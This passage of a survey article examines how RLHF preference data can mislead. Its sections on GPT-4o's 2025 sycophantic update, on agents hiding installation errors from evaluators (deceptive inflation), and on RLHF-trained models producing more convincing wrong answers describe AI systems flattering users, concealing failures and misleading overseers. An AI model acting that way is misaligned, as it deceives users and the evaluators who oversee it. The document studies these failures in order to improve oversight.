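|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 40.6 | 42.0 |
| Tie in ratings only | 27.5 | 29.7 |
| Tie in comparisons only | 17.5 | 19.4 |
| Opposite winners | 14.2 | 8.9 |

Ratings and rankings disagreed on about 60 percent of pairs, mostly because one produced a tie and the other a winner. Ties are common in ratings because there are only seven scores and about 80 percent of the answers scored above 4. Even where both formats picked a winner, they picked different ones in 34 percent of cases for humans and 38 percent for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The two formats agreed on 40.6 percent of pairs for humans, only slightly more than the 33 percent expected from two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same shares of ties and wins.

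Some of the human disagreement comes from using different people for each format. When a fourth worker compared answers that three others had already compared, the verdicts matched only 62.7 percent of the time, counting a tie in just one verdict as half a match. Differences between people can't explain the result for GPT-3.5-Turbo, since the same model gave both kinds of judgment.

The format used for evaluation also affected which trained model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers to new prompts. When people compared the chosen answers with those of an older OpenAI model, training on ratings raised the win rate by 5.3 percentage points and training on comparisons raised it by 11.2. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 5 points from training on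 ratings and 4.3 from training on comparisons, a difference too small to favor either method on 553 prompts.

Newer models show the same problem, especially when answers are similar. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had models both score and compare answers. GPT-5-Chat's scores agreed with its comparisons 78 percent of the time when the answers came from six models of very different ability, but 42 percent of the time when it judged six answers from a single model. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 69 and 33 percent.

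Coarse scales explain part of this. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3.1-70B's scores on a five-point scale conflicted with its comparisons in 23 percent of pairs. The conflicts fell to 15 percent when they used a finer scale and averaged over the model's probabilities for each score. Averaging can separate answers that have the same likeliest score. For example, if a model gives one answer a 60 percent chance of a 4 and a 40 percent chance of a 5, and another answer a 90 percent chance of a 4 and a 10 percent chance of a 5, the likeliest score is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.4 and 4.1.

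In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same people give both ratings and comparisons, unlike Bansal and colleagues. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. The experts' rankings scored 0.795 on a 0-to-1 measure of agreement when derived from comparisons, and 0.697 when derived from ratings. Comparisons still had the advantage when the researchers used equal numbers of judgments from each format.

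### Judging options alone or side by side

Psychologists knew long before language models that people's preferences can depend on how they are asked. In Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, 173 students chose between pairs of bets. One bet in each pair was safe, such as a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The other offered a bigger prize, such as a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. These two bets are worth almost the same on average. About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

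The students often chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the other. Of the 173 students, 127 priced the other bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe one. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people set a price by starting from the prize and adjusting downward, but have no such starting point when they choose. The effect persisted when 14 students played for real money, and *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports it again among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

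Ratings of how attractive a bet was depended mainly on the chance of winning, as choices did, so these reversals are a more direct warning about willingness to pay than about ratings. Research on whether people see options together or separately is more relevant to ratings and comparisons. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes an experiment in which people decided what salary to offer two programmers. One had written 70 programs in the required language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. People who saw both candidates offered $33,200 to the experienced one and $31,200 to the one with better grades. People who saw only the experienced candidate offered $26,800, while those who saw only the one with better grades offered $32,700. Everyone answered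 in dollars, so the reversal must have come from seeing the candidates together or apart.

Hsee and colleagues explain this by how easy each quality is to judge in isolation. People at a university know what a grade average of 4.9 means, but few know whether 10 programs is a lot until they see a candidate with 70. Separate judgments therefore depend more on what is easy to judge than on what matters. In an extreme case, Hsee (1998) found that people judged a set of 24 intact dishes more favorably than a set that added a few more intact dishes and some broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one.

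*How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* extends this explanation to gambles. People preferred riskier gambles when they judged gambles separately and safer ones when they judged them together, whether they were choosing or setting prices.

An annotator who rates a single answer has no other answer to compare it with. A friendly tone or a spelling mistake is easy to judge, but the annotator may not notice that an answer about a drug lists only three of its ten dangerous interactions. A second answer that lists all ten makes the omission obvious. Bansal and colleagues found some evidence that seeing answers together matters. When annotators rated both answers in a pair side by side, on the same seven-point scale, the resulting preferences differed from those based on separate ratings for 58 percent of pairs. But the researchers did not repeat the separate ratings with new annotators,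 so it is unclear how much of this difference was ordinary inconsistency.

Comparisons are not necessarily better. Users normally see only one answer, so a difference that stands out side by side may not matter to them. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, notes that the experiments leave open whether either way of judging is reliable.

### Noise, different questions or unsettled preferences

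Ratings and comparisons may conflict because people have stable preferences that one or both formats measure with random error. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. Bansal and colleagues found that the formats conflicted more often when answers had similar ratings, and Feng and colleagues found the same when the answers came from one model. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons responsible for most inconsistency often matter least for recovering an overall ranking. This is less reassuring for training, where the reward model has to choose among similar answers from one model. Still, if random error is the whole problem, more annotators and finer scales will solve it.

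Random error should produce reversals in both directions. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, students chose the safe bet but priced the other higher in 42.5 percent of cases, and did the opposite in 3.1 percent. Lichtenstein and Slovic also interviewed a student who had chosen the safe bet all three times and priced the other bet higher all three times. Random error can't explain why the student was consistent within each format but not between them.

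Ratings and comparisons may instead measure different things. A rating may record how close an answer comes to what the annotator expected, while a comparison records which answer does better on the points where they differ. Both could then be accurate even when they disagree, and collecting more ratings of the same kind would not make them agree. A learner that modeled how each format works could combine them, as in Jeon and colleagues' framework.

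A third possibility is that people have no settled preference until someone asks. A manager may never have considered how many programs are worth one point of grade average, and may decide differently depending on which candidates they see. Models seem to do something similar. When Feng and colleagues had models write down their criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair of answers, inconsistency between the two orders of presentation fell by 16 percent. If preferences form this way, there may be no earlier goal for the data to identify, and a developer who picks a format helps decide what goals the model learns.

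These explanations can all be partly true, and the experiments with language models don't show how much each contributes. Having the same people repeat each format would help. If repeated ratings conflicted with one another as often as ratings conflict with comparisons, noise alone could explain the results.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ratings can also mislead even when they accurately measure a user's reaction. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

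The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer gets 1 from the primary signal and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. With no weight on approval, the honest answer leads by 0.4. With 40 percent of the weight on approval, it leads by only 0.08:

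0.6 × (1 − 0.6) + 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.9) = 0.08

With the penalty strength β at 0.1, training then multiplies the odds of the honest answer by about 2.2 (exp(0.8)) instead of about 55 (exp(4)). The flattering answer becomes much more common even though it still has the lower reward. Above 50 percent, the flattering answer has the higher reward.

OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. Its offline evaluations ran the model on fixed sets of prompts, but none that informed deployment decisions tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small number of users who got the update seemed to like it. But those tests relied on measures such as thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they partly measured the same approval that training had rewarded. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called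 this "the wrong call".

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions and block releases over behavior problems even when the metrics are good. It also planned an optional trial phase for users who wanted to give feedback early. OpenAI's account is an early assessment and includes no test with only the thumbs signal removed, so it is unknown whether, or how much, that signal contributed to the sycophancy.

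### Approval and later benefit

A thumbs-up measures approval, which is how much a person likes an answer when they rate it. Benefit is how much better off the answer leaves them, which may become clear only later. Someone who asks whether to quit a job and sell a new product may give enthusiastic encouragement a thumbs-up that evening and lose their savings within a year. They rated the answer sincerely, but before they could know how the plan would turn out.

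OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Asking people later lets them consider the consequences, but by then they may not remember which answer influenced them. Someone who has enjoyed a year of flattery may also still be satisfied.

A judge can also approve of an answer that doesn't meet the user's need. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) had models revise answers with or without access to a user's complaint. In most settings, a model comparing the two revisions preferred the one made without the complaint, even though those revisions fixed the problem less often.

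Thumbs data can also mislead because users choose whether to click. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 1 percent of them click thumbs-up, while 10 percent of the 100 dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. The developer sees 9 positive and 10 negative clicks, or 47 percent approval, although 90 percent of users are satisfied. If a more flattering model makes satisfied users twice as likely to click, approval rises to 64 percent even though no more users are satisfied. Paid annotators avoid this problem because they rate whatever they receive, but they have to guess what the user wanted.

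### Where ratings work

Users who rate answers to their own requests know things that contractors don't. A woman flying to Vienna for a wedding can give a thumbs-down to a flight that lands after the ceremony, even if her request never mentioned the wedding. OpenAI considers such ratings useful because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong".

Ratings can also show whether an answer is good enough to use, because they indicate the absolute level of reward, which comparisons can't identify. If two answers both recommend dangerous doses, a comparison still ranks one above the other, while low scores for both show that neither should reach a patient.

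Ratings work best when experts score a well-defined quality. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), experts' direct scores for one set of texts had a rank correlation of 0.85 with scores derived from people's comparisons, where 1 would mean the two orders were identical. Reference points also help. Hsee and colleagues give the example of two applicants who scored 610 and 590 on a test. Someone judging either applicant alone can't tell whether the score is good without knowing something about the test, such as its average of 600.

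Zhao, Lin and colleagues combined the two formats, using comparisons to order the paintings and fixing the 1-to-5 scale with paintings whose ratings the experts closely agreed on. Two statistical methods then gave scores that differed by 0.157 points on average, compared with 0.282 when the scale wasn't fixed this way. Fixing the scale gives the numbers a shared meaning, at least for these experts, but it doesn't prove that a step from 1 to 2 matters as much as a step from 4 to 5.

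Asking raters a separate question about rare, serious faults can be more useful than giving them a finer scale. In the study by Ouyang and colleagues, for instance, contractors marked harmful advice separately from the overall score. If one answer in a hundred recommends a fatal dose, raters can mark that answer as harmful, and better phrasing in the others can't offset it unless the developer combines the two judgments into one number.

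## Differences that evaluators do not notice

A separate question about harmful advice helps only if raters can recognize harmful advice. Suppose two answers about a child's medicine are identical, except that one gives the correct dose of 5 milliliters and the other gives an overdose of 15. If the raters don't know the right dose and don't look it up, about half of them will pick each answer. They would split the same way over two answers that differ only in calling the medicine "safe" or "well tolerated". An even split can therefore occur either because the answers are about equally good or because raters missed an important difference. In both cases, the Bradley–Terry model gives the two answers about the same reward, so training doesn't favor the correct dose over the overdose.

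### A model of limited attention

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proposes a model that separates these two cases. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two choice probabilities. A 50–50 vote has log-odds of 0, and a 73–27 vote has log-odds of 1. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds equal the difference between the rewards. Xing's version is

log-odds = default + attention × true difference

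The true difference is how much better an annotator would judge one answer to be after considering everything relevant. Attention, which can't be negative, measures how strongly that difference affects the vote. The default is a tendency to pick one of the answers regardless of its value, perhaps because it comes first or looks more thorough. Both attention and the default can vary from pair to pair.

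A true difference of 4 with attention of 0.05 and a true difference of 0.2 with attention of 1 both give log-odds of 0.2, or a vote of about 55 to 45. If attention is zero, the vote depends only on the default, and a default of 0.5 gives one answer 62 percent of the votes however bad it is.

Xing presents the equation as a simplification inspired by rational inattention, an economic theory about people for whom getting information takes time or effort. They examine the evidence only as far as seems worthwhile, so their choices follow the true difference less closely when checking takes more time or effort. Xing does not claim that the theory proves the equation in general.

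### Correct majorities, wrong ranking

If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, all the differences shrink by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. If attention varies, a reward model can rank answers wrongly even when most evaluators prefer the better answer in every pair. Xing gives an example with no defaults and three answers, whose true values are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. In this example, e is a small positive number.

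| Comparison | True difference | Attention | Log-odds | Vote if e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | e | e | 60–40 |
| A over C | 2 | e/2 | e | 60–40 |
| B over C | 1 | 5e | 5e | 88–12 |

Attention might vary like this if C is a copy of B with one glaring mistake added, while A has a different layout and advantages that take effort to find.

A reward model gives each answer one number, so its gaps have to add up. A's lead over C must equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C, which is 6e, but the direct comparison of A and C gives only e. No rewards fit all three votes, and training finds a compromise. When e is small and each pair has equally many votes, the compromise is the set of rewards with the smallest total squared error. With C's reward fixed at 0 and a and b as the other two rewards, that means minimizing

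(a − b − e)² + (a − e)² + (b − 5e)²

The minimum is where 2a − b = 2e and 2b − a = 4e, which gives a = 8e/3 and b = 10e/3. The reward model therefore ranks B above A, although A is the best answer and won both its comparisons. The order is still wrong when e is 0.4, which is too large for the approximation to be accurate. The exact rewards are then about 0.99 for A and 1.11 for B.

The outcome also depends on which pairs the developer collects. Without the comparison of B and C, rewards of e for A and 0 for B and C would fit the remaining votes perfectly, and A would rank first. Annotators judged that comparison correctly, but including it made the ranking wrong.

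### What unlimited votes leave open

Even an unlimited number of votes on a pair determines only one number, the log-odds, which depends on three unknowns: the true difference, attention and the default. Log-odds of 0.2 could come from a large difference with little attention or a small difference with full attention. They could also come from a default of 0.5, attention of 0.1 and a true difference of −3, which would make the more popular answer much worse. Xing proves that for any set of true values and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces all the votes exactly. Even without defaults, any true values that agree with the majorities fit the votes if attention can vary freely between pairs. The true values therefore can't be identified from votes alone, and a larger reward model can't recover them without some further assumption about attention and defaults.

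Low attention is expensive even if a developer knows exactly how low it is and there is no default. To find out which of two answers is better with at most a 5 percent chance of error, the developer needs at least

3.24 / (attention × true difference)²

votes. With a true difference of 1, that is 81 votes when attention is 0.2 and 324 when it is 0.1. Halving attention halves the signal in each vote but leaves the noise about the same. Since noise in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of votes, half the signal requires four times as many votes.

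If votes on a pair of answers split evenly because nobody can see the difference, further votes on that pair will be random. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, a vote is most informative when the two answers are equally likely to win, so choosing pairs by this measure would mean collecting more of these votes. Showing fewer pairs to annotators who can examine them properly may be a better use of the same budget.

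### A test on Chatbot Arena votes

Uneven attention should produce log-odds that don't add up, as in the example with A, B and C. Xing looked for this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a prompt to two language models and vote for the better answer. Xing treated each model as a single item. After excluding ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

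The analysis splits the log-odds into a part that a single score for each model can reproduce and a remainder, called the cyclic part. The cyclic part makes up 31 percent of the total sum of squares in the three-answer example and 4.2 percent in the Arena votes. Chance alone would produce some cyclic part, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes in which the Bradley–Terry model was exactly true. The cyclic part averaged 2.5 percent in these simulations and was below 3.5 percent in 95 percent of them.

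The excess is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.008), but it is small. After an adjustment for noise, describing each model by a single score loses about 0.0013 bits per vote. The result is also somewhat fragile, since counting each tie as half a win for both models raises the p-value to 0.06. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) points out that a cyclic part doesn't have to mean that majorities run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The majorities in the three-answer example, for instance, don't form such a circle.

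Xing does not claim that inattention caused the excess. Combining votes from many people and prompts can produce the same pattern, and the website chose which models to pair. The excess was largest for coding prompts, where checking an answer takes effort. But it was absent for mathematics, where checking can be just as hard, and the votes on each topic were too few to be conclusive.

We can infer little from the small cyclic part about how much evaluators miss, because a bias that they all share leaves no cyclic part. Suppose the better of two answers is worth 1 and the worse one 0, attention is 0.5, and the worse answer gets a bonus of 1 for looking thorough. The fitted rewards are then 0.5 for the better answer and 1 for the worse one. If each answer has a fixed bonus of this kind and attention is constant, the log-odds add up perfectly and we can't detect the mistake from the votes.

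### Length and style

Length is the best-known feature of this kind. Seeing which answer is longer is easier than checking the claims in either one. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's counterpart to Chatbot Arena, warns that some users may not read both answers before voting and may go by length, tone or formatting. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer answers win slightly more often in preference data and that RLHF greatly amplifies this imbalance. Controlling for length substantially changes how models rank in crowdsourced votes.

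Removing the bias is difficult because length is partly a sign of quality. An answer that lists all ten dangerous interactions of a drug is longer than one that lists three, so a uniform penalty on length can remove useful content. *Reward Bias Substitution* also argues that reward models rely on several such features at once, so correcting for one pushes training toward the others. For example, a language model that is no longer rewarded for writing more might still be rewarded for sounding more certain.

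Correcting a reward model's preference for longer answers can go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on mathematics answers with padding that did not make them wrong. An older model scored the padded versions higher, while some of the newest ones scored them lower.

Reward models share only some of people's tastes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models matched people fairly well in how often they preferred structured answers, but differed much more over jargon and vague statements. *BiasReducer* (2026) built a test from Arena votes in which people had preferred the shorter or plainer answer, so voters evidently aren't always swayed by length and formatting.

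A reward model may depend more on an answer's length when its training labels contain less information. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on comparisons after swapping the winner and loser in some of them. As the share of swapped labels rose from zero to half, where the labels contained no information, the correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 to 0.39. The damage is hard to spot because swapping 10 percent of the labels lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

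Wu also tested how well annotators keep track of what they are comparing. Fifty people chose between pairs of answers and then explained their choices. On one trial in five, the explanation page showed them the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They didn't object to 91 percent of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet. The experiment doesn't show that people chose carelessly, because the swaps came after the choices, when participants could no longer see both answers. But they evidently remembered little about how the answers differed.

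### Failures that never reach the evaluator

Attention helps evaluators only if they can see the evidence. An agent may run hundreds of commands and show the evaluator a short log, a situation researchers call partial observability. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) is the standard early analysis of RLHF under these conditions.

In their main example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics cards. If the CUDA installation fails, the log normally contains an error message, but the agent can discard such messages by adding a short instruction to the command. An evaluator who sees a log with no mention of CUDA can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

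Suppose a visible failure is worth −5 to the user, a hidden failure −6 because it is harder to repair, and no attempt 0. If the evaluator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a log without errors hides a failure, such a log seems to be worth 0.1 × (−6), or −0.6. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the evaluator prefers it to a log that shows the error 99 percent of the time. Training therefore rewards the agent for hiding errors, even though hiding them makes the user worse off. The evaluator's estimate may be sensible for agents in general, but it goes wrong here because training changes how often this agent hides failures.

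Evaluators who are too suspicious cause a different problem. In another example, the agent installs a Python package whose installer prints nothing when it succeeds. If the evaluator suspects that silence means the agent skipped the job, training favors a setting that prints a long report, which the user would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, where the agent gives up real value to avoid seeming worse than it is. They call the first problem deceptive inflation, where the agent looks better because the evaluator overestimates it more. They prove that if training leads to behavior that looks best but isn't, that behavior must involve at least one of these problems, provided that what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened and not on chance.

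A learner that knows exactly what the evaluator saw and believed can sometimes correct for this. In simulations, such a learner found the best behavior in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, although Lang and colleagues attributed one of the three successes to luck. This correction isn't always possible. For example, a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was discarding errors, so the learner can't tell from the evaluator's choices whether the user values those two outcomes differently.

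Later work has proposed several remedies. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests that, when the evaluator sees only part of what happened, the reward model should see only that part during training. Otherwise the reward model may receive a favorable judgment together with an error message the evaluator never saw, and learn that such errors are good. *RLHS* (2025) proposes asking people for feedback after they have seen the consequences, when their judgment is harder to influence. This also makes their approval better match what benefits them. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) treats training as a game between the agent and a monitor with limited evidence. It objects that methods that model the evaluator's beliefs need known correct answers or beliefs that researchers can measure, and open-ended tasks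 often provide neither.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

If a reward depends on what evaluators notice, training might teach a model to make its mistakes harder to notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that this happened with two small models that are now obsolete. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. People judged whether each model's outputs from before and after RLHF were correct, with up to three minutes for an answer and ten for a program.

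Training a language model with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes raised evaluators' approval of its answers by 9.4 percentage points but barely changed their correctness. Evaluators accepted 70.2 percent of its wrong answers, up from 46.7 percent before training. For wrong programs, the figure rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests than before, so they hadn't become lazier. But the trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable, and its wrong programs often passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote.

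Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the experiment, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code cut off the passages so early that 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered. The reward model didn't see the passage at all, so it could not check answers and could reward only how plausible the argument sounded. The researchers repeated the training with the full passages, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward no longer improved at the expense of correctness.

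They did this for only one of the three setups and did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The original result is therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It better shows what happens in the extreme case where correctness can't affect the reward, so the model can improve only by sounding more convincing.

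*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in different tasks. After RLHF, more than 80 percent of answers received the top satisfaction score, an increase of 48 percent. On the Marketplace benchmark, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

### Helping evaluators to see more

Evaluators may miss differences because of working conditions that developers can improve, but more time isn't a reliable remedy. In the 2024 experiment's reading task, evaluators had three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 15 minutes of ordinary reading, while the people who produced the answer key had no time limit. However, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found that much longer completion times did not consistently bring higher accuracy.

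An AI assistant can also help people check answers. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences that Gemini had written for users. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged 87.7 percent of them correctly, compared with 80.6 percent for the majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, people were right 71.3 percent of the time and the fact-checker 60.5 percent. Letting people decide those 280 raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

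The researchers then showed raters different parts of the fact-checker's output for those difficult sentences. Search results with selected quotations worked best. When the fact-checker was right, raters who saw them were right 79.3 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for unassisted raters. When the fact-checker was wrong, they did no worse than unassisted raters. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86 percent when it was right, but significantly lowered accuracy when it was wrong. Two opposing sets of arguments, a simple form of debate, made no clear difference in either case. With the quotations, the combined system reached 91.3 percent accuracy.

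When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent, and the quotations no longer improved accuracy on the difficult sentences. Showing raters the full output, with verdicts and confidence, now made them less accurate than giving them no help.

Shi and colleagues tested assistance on a wider range of tasks in 2026, including spotting lies by language models and judging whether an agent's plan was safe. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, chosen so that both people and models made mistakes. Groups of three unassisted people were right on 62.5 percent of the items and Claude Sonnet on 65.3 percent, but they were often wrong on different ones. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have been right on 78 percent of them.

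One form of assistance showed raters up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. Another had Gemini divide the task into smaller questions and fill in the answers it was confident about.

| Accuracy of human groups | Unassisted (%) | Assisted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All items, candidate answers | 62.5 | 61.7 |
| Items Sonnet got wrong, candidate answers | 36.7 | 20.6 |
| All items, smaller questions | 62.5 | 64.5 |
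| Items Gemini got wrong, smaller questions | 36.2 | 21.8 |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. The share of unsafe plans they recognized also fell, from 89.7 percent to 81.2 percent with candidate answers and 84.9 percent with smaller questions. The comparison is observational, so some of the differences may have other causes, and neither assistant could search the web. Still, in Xing's terms, the assistance seems to have worked more like a default in favor of the model's answer than like extra attention. The quotations in Jain and colleagues' study came closer to raising attention, because they gave raters something to check without supplying a conclusion.

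The two models' mistakes also overlapped more with each other than either model's did with those of unassisted people, so a second model cannot fully replace a human check. But someone still has to know when to trust the human. Shi and colleagues tested methods for deciding this across 260 combinations of method and dataset. Even with the best rule for each combination, the results were on average 0.3 percentage points worse than always relying on the better of the two sources.

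### Measuring how hard the choice was

Developers can also record how long evaluators take to decide. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that these times take almost no effort to collect. People tend to decide faster when their preference is strong, so *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses decision times to tell strong preferences from weak ones when both lead to the same choices.

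Xing tested the idea on data from an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took an average of 2.2 seconds to choose when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits. For the same true difference, an extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with about as large a rise in the log-odds of choosing it as one full step of real advantage. Looking longer may have influenced the choice, or people may have looked longer at the bar they were already leaning toward.

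Judging bars is much simpler than judging answers, where response time also depends on reading speed and the length of the answers. *ResponseRank* calls response times a particularly promising signal, but says that measuring how well a model has learned strength of preference is an open problem. Response times are also least useful for differences that nobody notices. An annotator who doesn't know that 15 milliliters is an overdose has no reason to decide faster than they would between two equally good answers.

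The experimenters in the bar experiment could measure attention directly because they knew the true differences. Some people's choices were six times as sensitive to those differences as others'. Developers could do something similar by planting errors in answers and counting how many the annotators catch. This would measure their attention to those kinds of errors, but not to errors that the developers themselves would miss.

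## One score learned from people who disagree

Annotators who notice every difference between two answers may still disagree about which is better. Standard RLHF fits one reward to everyone's comparisons, so it has to settle these disagreements somehow.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the data, such as the annotator's income or the instructions the annotator was following. In the paper's example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' comparisons of answers. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The data don't include income, so the reward model learns to score answers higher when they leave out the grant. This benefits most users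 slightly, but students who need the grant may never hear of it.

### A winner that nobody ranks first

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning with hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, the voting rule that gives an answer credit for each rival it beats. They assume unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a short proof. If an answer's predicted average win rate differed from its actual one, changing its reward would improve the fit. The two rates are therefore equal at the best fit, and answers with higher win rates have higher rewards.

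Suppose two equally large groups judge four answers, and everyone always picks the answer they value more.

| Answer | Value to group 1 | Value to group 2 | Average value | Average win rate (%) | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 50 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67 | 0.53 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 0 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 33 | −0.53 |

B gets half the votes against A, half against C and all of them against D. It gets the highest reward, although nobody ranks it first and its average value is a fifth of A's or C's. With a penalty strength of 0.1, training would multiply the odds of B relative to A by about 200.

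B leads only because the options include D, an answer that nobody likes much. Without D, the other three would tie. Adding paraphrases of D would extend B's lead without changing anyone's preferences. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) found in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that survey data can be just as sensitive to which options are compared. They estimated how much different groups favored each option in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136.

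In the earlier example with three queries, the Borda count rejected a compromise that served every query well, but here it picks one that serves everyone badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the average values from such comparisons. But when hidden context only adds random variation that is independent and equally large for every answer, the Borda order normally matches the order of the averages.

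They also tested the effect of hidden context on real data. In a public dataset from Anthropic, annotators had judged half of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was more harmless. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, with no labels showing which standard applied to each comparison. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

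| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak (%) | Agreed with helpfulness judgments (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Harmlessness | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Both | 25.1 | 68.2 |

Harmful answers to these prompts often follow the user's request more closely, so the helpfulness labels made the combined model score them higher. The percentages describe reward models, not chatbots trained with them. A developer who had recorded which instructions annotators followed could avoid this problem by training two reward models.

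### How much noise helps

Real people don't always pick the answer they value more. Suppose everyone in the four-answer example followed a Bradley–Terry model based on their own values, with β = 10, where β measures how reliably the better answer wins. Group 1 would almost always choose A over B, while group 2 would choose B over A only 73 percent of the time. A would win 63 percent of all comparisons with B, and both A and C would rank above B.

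Gölz and colleagues calculate how much value can still be lost. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that everyone follows a Bradley–Terry model with the same β, and that the number of people is unlimited. If each person supplies one comparison and there are many answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

If training doesn't penalize the model for moving away from its starting point and the answers in each pair are drawn independently, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of this number.

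| β | How often a person picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 (%) | Best distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

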